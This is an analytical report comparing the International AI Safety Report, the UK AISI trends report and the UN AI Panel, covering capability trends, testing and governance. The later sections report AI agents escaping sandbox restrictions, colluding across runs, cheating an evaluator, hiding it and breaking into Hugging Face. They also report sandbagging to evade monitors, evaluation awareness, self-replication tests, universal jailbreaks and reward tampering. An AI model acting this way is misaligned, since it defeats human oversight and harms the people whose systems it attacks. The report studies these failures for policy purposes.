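The report therefore goes out of date much more in the year after publication than in the delay before it. If the team cut production time by two months but still published once a year, readers in the last weeks before the next edition would have evidence 12 months old. With a four-month doubling time, that evidence would still be off by a factor of 8.

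Key Updates help more, but how much depends on their timing. Readers of the January 2025 edition waited ten months from its cut-off for new figures on capabilities. Assuming a four-month doubling time, the update reduced the largest understatement from a factor of 11 to just under 6. An update after seven months would have reduced it to about 3.4. The Australian department's page, last revised in June 2026, still lists only two Key Updates, both from before the 2026 edition.

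The formula can also make an edition look more current than it is, because a figure may be much older than the cut-off date. The 2026 edition says that the most capable systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours. METR's chart puts Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the edition, at about 12 hours. That is more than five times as long, whereas the table predicts a ratio of at most 1.6. The two-hour figure seems to date from August 2025, so it was six months old rather than two, and METR's new tasks probably account for part of the remaining gap. A measurement date beside each score would help readers more than one cut-off date for the whole volume.

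### Five statements from February 2026

**Agents.** The 2026 edition says that reliably automating long or complex tasks is not yet feasible. METR's figures show that the numbers behind this statement were out of date almost at once, but the judgement about reliability has held up better. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

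Bengio and colleagues put GPT-5 at about 25% on FrontierMath, but later results have clearly overtaken that figure. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared that tier saturated. Bengio and colleagues also write that most experts agree AI cannot solve mathematics and science problems that need novel insight. That claim looks out of date, at least for mathematics, because they describe FrontierMath as requiring creative proof strategies.

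**Cyberattacks.** The edition leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, which nobody can settle yet. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, but defenders can use such a model too. Bengio and colleagues made a more specific statement in the first Key Update, which is now out of date. They wrote that AI systems had significant weaknesses in carrying out full attacks without human guidance, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

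The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and it states that current systems lack the capabilities for this. No such event is publicly known, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents in the July incident once it had found them, so the statement has held in that narrow sense. But the absence of a disaster does not show whether systems still lack the capabilities, and good test results are also weak evidence because of evaluation awareness.

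The report found no overall effect on employment but weaker demand for some early-career workers, and this finding has held. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reached much the same conclusion in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, which found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations 19% below that of their peers. Firms take time to change whom they hire, which may be why this finding has stayed current much longer than the scores.

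### Scenarios and forecasts

The OECD describes four scenarios for AI in 2030, each with a historical parallel. If progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, AI systems do tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable. If it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did, the systems are useful assistants that make fewer mistakes on longer tasks. If it continues at the recent pace, as progress in computer chips did for decades, AI systems complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, as DNA sequencing did, AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but do not assign them probabilities.

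The results of 2026 have already narrowed this range a little, because they contradict the lowest scenario, in which gains stop after 2025. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than that scenario describes.

The scenario of continued progress also depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. The edition puts the 80% horizon at about half an hour, which would have to double a little more than eight times to reach the scenario's working month of about 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, that would take until late 2030. If the faster rate of four months per doubling persisted, it would happen two years earlier, in autumn 2028.

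Some of the uncertainty comes from how the edition presents its figures. One passage gives a 125-fold increase by 2030 in the computing power used to train the largest models, while another gives a roughly 3,000-fold increase if the current trend of fivefold growth a year continues. At that rate, the smaller increase takes three years and the larger takes five, so the passages may start from different dates. An official planning for electricity demand would need to know which figure to use.

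The forecasts are easier to check than the scenarios because they are more exact. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an even chance that AI would answer 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems correctly by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Astra's score on much harder problems in September 2026 suggests that AI had already passed both marks by then. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) similarly concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

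This should affect how a reader uses the edition's other forecasts. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that the next few years would see six years' worth of AI progress in two. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. If both groups tend to expect too little of AI, these numbers may be too low, but being wrong about test scores does not prove that they are wrong about everything else. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100, and no result so far can show whether that is too late.

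Wide ranges can help a government identify measures that would be worth their cost in all four scenarios, such as training staff to test models or setting up a system for reporting incidents. They are much less helpful for deciding on an expensive measure that would be worthwhile in only one or two.

To tell early which scenario is coming true, Bengio and colleagues suggest watching performance on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of capability, but they set no values that would favour one scenario over another. They could have done so with their own figures. From half an hour in December 2025, the 80% horizon would reach about an hour and forty minutes by December 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and four hours if it doubled every four. A result above two and a half hours would then be a reason to plan for the faster rate. METR could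 still measure this, because the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon and reaches the limit of what METR can measure later.

### Which findings last

Test scores were the part of the report that went out of date fastest, but its warnings about how to read them have held up. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues gave a SWE-bench Verified score that was already out of date on the day of publication. They also warned that models had memorised some of the benchmark's problems, citing an analysis that found up to 35% verbatim overlap. OpenAI confirmed the memorisation in an audit published in February 2026, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath,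 described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of all its problems.

Other lasting findings concern how a safeguard works or fails. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot recall them. Bengio and colleagues report that people can undo some attempts to remove harmful knowledge from such models by training them on fewer than 100 examples. That number may change, and the share of attacks that get past a model's defences will change with each new model, but developers will still lose control of the models they release. A legislator can base a rule on this with less fear of having to rewrite it in a year.

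Explanations of progress are less dependable. In May 2024 Bengio attributed recent gains mostly to training with ever more computing power and data, together with better algorithms. By October 2025 many of the largest gains came from work after the initial training and from giving models more computing time to answer. Bengio and colleagues noted that this has important implications for governance. For instance, a rule that identifies risky models by the computing power used to train them may miss a model that gained its abilities later.

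## The UK AI Security Institute's trends report: assessment by direct testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which provides most of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, also tests AI models itself. It began in November 2023 and at first shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published an overview for the public, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025, a few weeks too late for the 2026 edition of the Safety Report.

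By then AISI had studied more than 30 of the most capable AI systems. The Trends Report focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025 and covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. Developers gave AISI access through an interface for sending prompts to a model and receiving its answers. In some cases AISI had access before the model's release, or with different safeguards from those in the public version. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model.

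AISI does not name the models it tested or the companies that made them, and it keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. Readers of the Trends Report therefore have to trust the testers, whereas they can look up most of the Safety Report's sources.

### Three sets of results

AISI applied METR's method to cyberattack tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. The time horizon at 50% success rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and AISI estimated that it was doubling roughly every eight months.

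AISI also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 tasks, of which the Trends Report uses 11. They cover obtaining computing power, obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto other machines and keeping it running there. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

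That does not mean these two models would have had a 60% chance of escaping, since self-replication requires success at several stages in a row without anybody noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The best models also did worse at the later stages than at getting money and computing power, and the test tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

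In a biology study, novices wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would imply about 34% for the group with a model. The Safety Report left open how far practical obstacles still hold novices back. This study suggests that writing the plan has become less of an obstacle, but it did not test whether the same people could carry the plan out. AISI reports that novices with access to a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and it hopes to publish more of those results.

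### How the cyber estimate changed

AISI revised its eight-month estimate of the doubling time within a few months. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the cyber time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at eight months per doubling. AISI published the new figure in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. It gave no third doubling time because it could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

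The two estimates conflict less than they seem. The body of the Trends Report describes eight months as an upper bound, though the executive summary omits this. The later estimate also uses data starting in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the chart in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023. As with METR's figures, some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of period.

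AISI also explained how uncertain its estimate was. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Leaving out any one model kept the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result did not depend on a single system. But Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, so AISI's test, like METR's, is close to the limit of what it can measure.

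AISI deliberately lowered the scores by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without a limit, the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. In its simulated attacks on small company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them.

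The Safety Report could not have made this correction as quickly between annual editions. Even so, the public waited about three months for a figure that the British government's testers already had. An annual assessment that stopped taking evidence in March or April would have published the old figure.

### What testing adds and what it misses

AISI can test models before their public release and give every developer's models the same tasks. Reviewers of published work usually rely on results from developers, who choose their own tests and settings. AISI's common tasks can therefore reveal differences that developers' own figures would obscure. In July 2026, for example, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments need such figures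 to judge how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely downloadable.

Testers can also attack a model's defences. AISI looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, and found one for every system it tested. For biological misuse, finding one took an expert ten minutes with one model and over seven hours with another released six months later. A reviewer with only the companies' descriptions of their safeguards could not have made this comparison.

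The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) aims to describe what frontier AI systems "can and cannot currently do". Tests are much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't, because a model may fail only because the testers used it badly. AISI raised a model's score on one set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points after spending two weeks improving the software and instructions around it. AISI often cannot train a model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it doesn't always give models as much computing power as they could use. Its results may therefore understate the danger from a determined attacker.

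Tests also provide little evidence about how people use a model, or how well it works in an organisation with real costs and delays, so AISI used surveys and trials as well. In a representative British sample of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. In an experiment on political questions, people who asked a chatbot and people who searched the internet improved their knowledge by almost the same amount.

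Unlike reviewing papers, direct testing can itself cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an investigation into why one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. An institute that tests dangerous abilities therefore needs secure facilities as well as good scientists.

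### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness may lead a model to behave better than usual, to hide an ability (which researchers call sandbagging), or to behave worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Testers who see only the behaviour may not know which has happened, so neither a good result nor a bad one is fully reliable.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models recognise tests. Two of them work at AISI. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google),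 the newest model scored highest.

These scores probably overstate what a model would notice without being asked, because the researchers asked directly. They also depend on the material, since all the models tended to judge text written by one of Anthropic's models as more like real use. The study did not examine whether models act on what they recognise.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on both sides. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found that the same kind of change had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through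 Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that other researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. So awareness can affect behaviour in some models, but a high rate of recognition doesn't prove that a particular test result is wrong.

Developers usually report how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This measure misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. AISI's check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, has the same weakness. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, although a few noticed the test and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitor could not detect.

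That possibility has become more serious. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without their noticing. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account. The trade news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort.

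The problem is worst for tests of whether a model will misbehave, rather than whether it can. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulations where they worked as research assistants at an AI company, and found no sabotage of safety research. They also measured how well the models could tell the simulation from real work, which lets readers judge how far to trust the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Declining is more useful to a government than giving a reassuring score that nobody can interpret.

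One possible remedy is to look inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators studying loss of control now need to do so, because they can no longer rely on outward behaviour alone. Only the developer can grant such access to a closed model, so evaluation awareness makes testers more dependent on the companies they are testing.

### Access to unreleased models

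AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, the latest version of its Mythos model. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only a week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a letter published that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

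Bloomberg then reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. On 12 October Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed this instruction (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The same day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

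Officials have confirmed the access but not the block. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and Narayan spoke of having worked to "retain" it. The account of what Washington asked for comes from press reports. Narayan did not claim that the arrangement was permanent, and told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

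The Trends Report's charts follow the best score so far, so if developers stopped giving AISI access to their strongest models, the line would flatten. Readers might then wrongly conclude that progress had slowed. AISI could guard against this by listing the important models it had not been able to test.

Testers who depend on companies might also be reluctant to embarrass them, and AISI's decision not to name models in the Trends Report could encourage that suspicion. AISI's later conduct is evidence against the suspicion. In September 2026 it reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it named Mythos 5 when it investigated its own incident.

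A law could require companies to submit models, but British law would not bind the American government. A paper announced by the University of Surrey in August 2026 recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The paper is about access to advanced AI in general, but such an agreement could also cover testing. It would still depend on the goodwill of the country where the developers are based.

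### Could the institutes supply shared measurements?

Pouget and colleagues considered the network of AI safety institutes as a host for the annual report. That network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If its members ran the same tests and published the results together, a global assessment such as the UN panel's would have measurements that came neither from companies nor from a single government.

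So far the network's public work has mostly concerned how to test. In July 2025 AISI announced a joint exercise on AI agents, which it said was meant to improve testing methods. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The members discussed points of agreement and open questions in February 2026, and met in Seoul in July to continue setting out best practice. This groundwork is necessary because AISI's experience suggests that institutes using different test settings would get different results. In 2026 it found that raising the limit on computing power changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the most advanced systems appeared to improve.

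The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. They found it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

The whole network could most easily start with open-weight models. Any institute can download one and examine its internals without permission from a company or the US government, and other institutes can repeat its tests. The institutes could agree on a set of tasks, a limit on computing power and a publication date, and keep only the most dangerous tasks secret. But open-weight models lag behind the frontier by some months, so these measurements would come late for the abilities that worry governments most. For unreleased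 models, a global assessment would still have to rely on the few institutes that developers and their governments choose to give access.

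## The UN Scientific Panel on AI, its first report and its brief on AI agents

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments had promised such a body in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Panel's 40 members review the evidence on AI, publish an annual report and issue thematic briefs on subjects too urgent to wait for the next report.

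The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do about AI. The United Nations (2026) announced that the Panel would present its first report on the opening day of the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Each session ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated text, so no government has to accept or reject the Panel's findings.

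### Who sits on the Panel and what it may study

The UN chose the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reported that the General Assembly had confirmed all of them by 20 February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States and one from each of the others. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio co-chair the Panel. The other members include physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists and a philosopher, and Ressa has said that the numbers of men and women are almost equal.

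Eight of the Panel's 40 members come from Africa, whereas only three of the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report are African. Iran, Pakistan and Russia, which nominated nobody for that report, each have a national on the Panel. This should make the Panel's work more legitimate in countries that had no part in the British-led report. It may also make the work more salient, because members from those countries know which questions their governments are asking. But all the members, including the two Americans, serve in a personal capacity, so any government can point out that it never agreed to what its national signed.

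The list of members at the front of the Panel's first report gives each person's country but not their employer. Companies hold much of the evidence that the Panel has to judge, so readers have good reason to ask which members work for one. The Panel could easily answer that question by printing members' employers and financial interests beside their names.

The Panel may study AI only outside the military domain. This keeps it out of disputes about weapons, but cyberattacks are hard to classify as military or civilian, because an AI agent that can break into a company's network is useful to both criminals and armed forces. The Panel can assess how capable such agents are, but if it leaves out what armed forces do with them, governments will get an incomplete account of the danger.

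According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's findings do not need UN review or approval. The UN's digital technology office coordinates a secretariat, which also draws staff from the UN agencies for telecommunications and for education, science and culture. The secretariat gives the Panel administrative help, and substantive help on request, but does not direct the science. The Safety Report's writers have similar freedom from governments. Both projects have given up the commitment that governments make when they approve a text line by line.

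### A report written in six weeks

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva meeting. Its members had first met in person in Madrid in April. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa says that they had never worked together before and that they wrote the report in "about a month and a half". The United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

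Because the Panel worked quickly, its newest figures, from May, were about a month old at publication, compared with about two months for each full edition of the Safety Report. The Panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best score on the FrontierMath tiers the Panel covers rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The Panel also presented METR's time horizons better than the 2026 Safety Report, which gave only a long-run doubling time. The Panel's chart shows a longer-run doubling time of 6.6 months and a shorter one of 4.6 months since October 2024. If the faster growth continues until May 2027, when the next report is due, AI agents will then be completing tasks about six times as long as when the Panel stopped collecting figures.

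The report shows signs of haste elsewhere. In the executive summary, the Panel credits self-driving chemistry laboratories, in which AI chooses and runs the experiments, with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery, but the body of the report gives that figure for data throughput. A laboratory that collects ten times as much data may not discover useful materials ten times as fast, so a minister who reads only the summary would get the wrong idea.

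The Panel's discussion of jobs has a similar weakness. The Panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and near-zero effects on employment, hours and wages in Denmark. It takes this difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may well be true, but the results might also differ because the researchers measured different things. The American figure is for one age group in certain occupations, and the Panel does not say whether the Danish study looked at a comparable group.

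### What breadth adds and what it costs

The Panel covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- management, governance and reliability

Bengio's team dropped several of these subjects from the 2026 Safety Report, partly because it expected the UN panel to take them up, which the Panel has done. The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, and that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models. It cites an estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

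The report also offers practical help to countries with few AI specialists. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because an existing care network made sure they received treatment. A health ministry that buys the same software without such a network should expect less benefit. This finding will probably stay relevant longer than any test score in the report, because clinics and follow-up care change much more slowly than AI models.

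Breadth can also improve how a report covers safety. The Panel notes that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit the way people use AI locally. For example, a fraudster in East Africa might run a mobile-money scam in a local language. Writers who study mainly English-language tests could easily miss these problems.

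The Panel notes that developers lose control over open-weight models, but that a country that downloads one can keep sensitive data at home and keep using the model without the developer being able to cut off access. The Panel leaves it to governments to decide which matters more.

The cost of covering so much is that each subject gets very little space. The main text is only 36 pages long, and the section on the economy takes up two of them at most. The differences from the 2026 Safety Report are large:

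| | Panel's preliminary report | 2026 Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Opportunities and risks of AI in seven domains | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI, in eight sections |
| Preparation | About six weeks of writing | About a year |
| Writers | 40 Panel members | 33 writers, with comments from governments' nominees, companies and outside specialists |
| Final say | The members, by broad consensus | The chair |
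| Newest evidence at publication | About one month old | About two months old |

A legislator working on rules for the most advanced models would learn more from the Safety Report than from the Panel's report. The Panel's report would be a useful start for a minister deciding whether to train teachers or build data centres, who would find little on either in the Safety Report. This comparison is a little unfair to the Panel because it called its report preliminary. The fuller report due in 2027 will be a better test of whether 40 people can treat seven domains in depth.

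In its two-page last chapter, the Panel covers gaps in the evidence, the scope of its mandate and its next steps. At the launch, Ressa said scientists cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the economy and the labour market. Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of ten. She argued that most of the gaps come from a lack of access and common standards. For instance, nobody can compare how much energy and water different AI systems use, because developers have no common way of reporting it. Bengio added that studies of employment take a year or two, by which time AI has changed.

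Governments could close some of these gaps sooner than others. They could agree on a reporting standard for energy within a few years, after which the figures would arrive routinely. A standard would not make a two-year study of employment finish sooner, but governments could shorten the wait for evidence by giving statisticians regular data on how firms use AI. Ressa proposed something close to this when she asked for access that protects users' privacy.

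### Governments see what developers choose to show

The Panel's most important finding for other assessments may be that developers know far more than anyone else about the systems they have built and largely design the methods for testing them. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The Panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and contrasts this with the independent testing of medicines and aircraft.

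AISI is a partial exception because it runs its own tests, but it still depends on developers voluntarily giving it access to unreleased models. Most countries have no comparable body, and the Panel writes that most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The Panel's capability charts, like much of the Safety Report, use data from Epoch AI and METR. When both assessments report rapid progress, a government should therefore treat their findings as two readings of the same evidence rather than as independent confirmation.

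Developers have also begun to withhold some models that exceed their risk thresholds. According to the Panel, developers set these thresholds themselves, and nobody outside the companies verifies them by a common standard. A government that learns a company has withheld a model cannot tell whether the company was being cautious or whether a rival with a higher threshold would have released an equally dangerous model.

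### "Broad consensus" and the ban on recommendations

According to the report's disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably a slip for "unanimous". At the launch, Ressa claimed stronger agreement, calling the report the floor of the Panel's concern and the minimum that all members agreed on, because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation.

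The two descriptions do not match. If members could reject individual points, the report may contain claims that some of them think are wrong or exaggerated. People will quote single findings, and a reader who sees one about catastrophic risk cannot tell from the disclaimer whether all 40 members support it or only most of them. The Panel could keep its formula and still say how many members disagreed with the most disputed findings and why. That would also serve its mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus.

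The Panel's work must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and journalists at the launch pressed the co-chairs on this. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. An AFP reporter objected that the climate panel had spent years describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that scientists should establish what is true, while the Dialogue should deal with what people want, because mixing the two distorts the truth.

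That reason is sound, but the report does not always follow the rule. The Panel writes that legal incentives *are needed* to make companies develop safer systems, and that AI agents are a change that *demands action*. It also warns that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health care. All three statements take a position on policy, though few readers would object to the first two. The Panel could have listed the effects of a ban without judging it, which is what the rule seems to call for.

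The people involved with the report were less restrained than the report itself. Guterres introduced it by telling governments "do not wait". Ressa urged regulating the systems that spread online content instead of policing individual pieces of it, and presented this as the report's strongest directional claim. Bengio acknowledged that he and Ressa are active in policy debates outside the UN. They are entitled to be, but a government that dislikes their views may treat the report as part of their advocacy.

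### Two assessments with the same chair

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and jointly chairs the UN Panel. He knows what each project is covering, so they can divide the subjects between them. He can also warn one group when the other finds a mistake. His dual role makes the two less likely to publish conflicting findings from which a reluctant government could choose. That risk was a weakness of the 2024 proposal for two separate processes.

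But a second assessment is also valuable as a check on the first, and a shared chair weakens that check. If Bengio misjudges a risk, both reports may repeat the mistake. Governments that consider him too pessimistic can discount both. The reports already share much, including the idea of an evidence dilemma and a lot of their data.

However, he has much less power on the Panel than over the Safety Report. He appoints the Safety Report's writers and settles its wording, but on the Panel he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Ressa. The preliminary report also gives much space to subjects outside his main concerns, such as children's rights and the languages that AI serves badly, which is some evidence that he does not dominate it.

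The panel's reason for choosing AI agents and loss of control as the subject of its first thematic brief is less clear. Ressa mentioned at the launch that members had discussed a brief on children. Loss of control is the risk Bengio is best known for warning about, and he may have influenced the choice. A simpler explanation is that the break-in at Hugging Face became public between the launch and the brief.

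### The break-in at Hugging Face

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises events between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to be closed. With no human directing their individual steps, the agents got around the network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

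The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and that the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. They divided the work and shared discoveries. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

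According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no evidence of changes to its public models or software supply chain, but it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

The main dates are these:

- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* records.
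- 21 July: OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.
- August: METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published outside reviews.
- 21 September: the UN Panel published its brief.

The agents were active while the Panel was writing its preliminary report. As the Panel warned that governments depend on what developers share, some of the best evidence on AI agents was in OpenAI's systems, and no outsider had seen it.

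### What the Panel concluded, and how firmly

The Panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's independent investigation and wider research on AI agents. It did not conduct its own investigation, so its account of the incident is only as complete as the companies' disclosures and the access that OpenAI gave to outsiders.

The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report's narrower definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not reliably constrain its agents, but it did stop them. A minister using the Panel's definition could reasonably say that a loss of control had occurred for a time, while one using the Safety Report's could say that none had. The same person chairs both projects, so it should be possible to agree on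 one definition or at least explain the difference.

The brief's main argument is about why the incident happened. An ordinary AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and developers can often fix this by making it more competent. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel on why misalignment is harder to fix. A misaligned system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user intends, so making it better at planning may also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

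The Panel traces such goals to training. Developers reward a model for good results, and the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly, much like a student who copies the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. In reward tampering, the model interferes with the process that decides the reward, much like a student who changes the marks in the teacher's computer.

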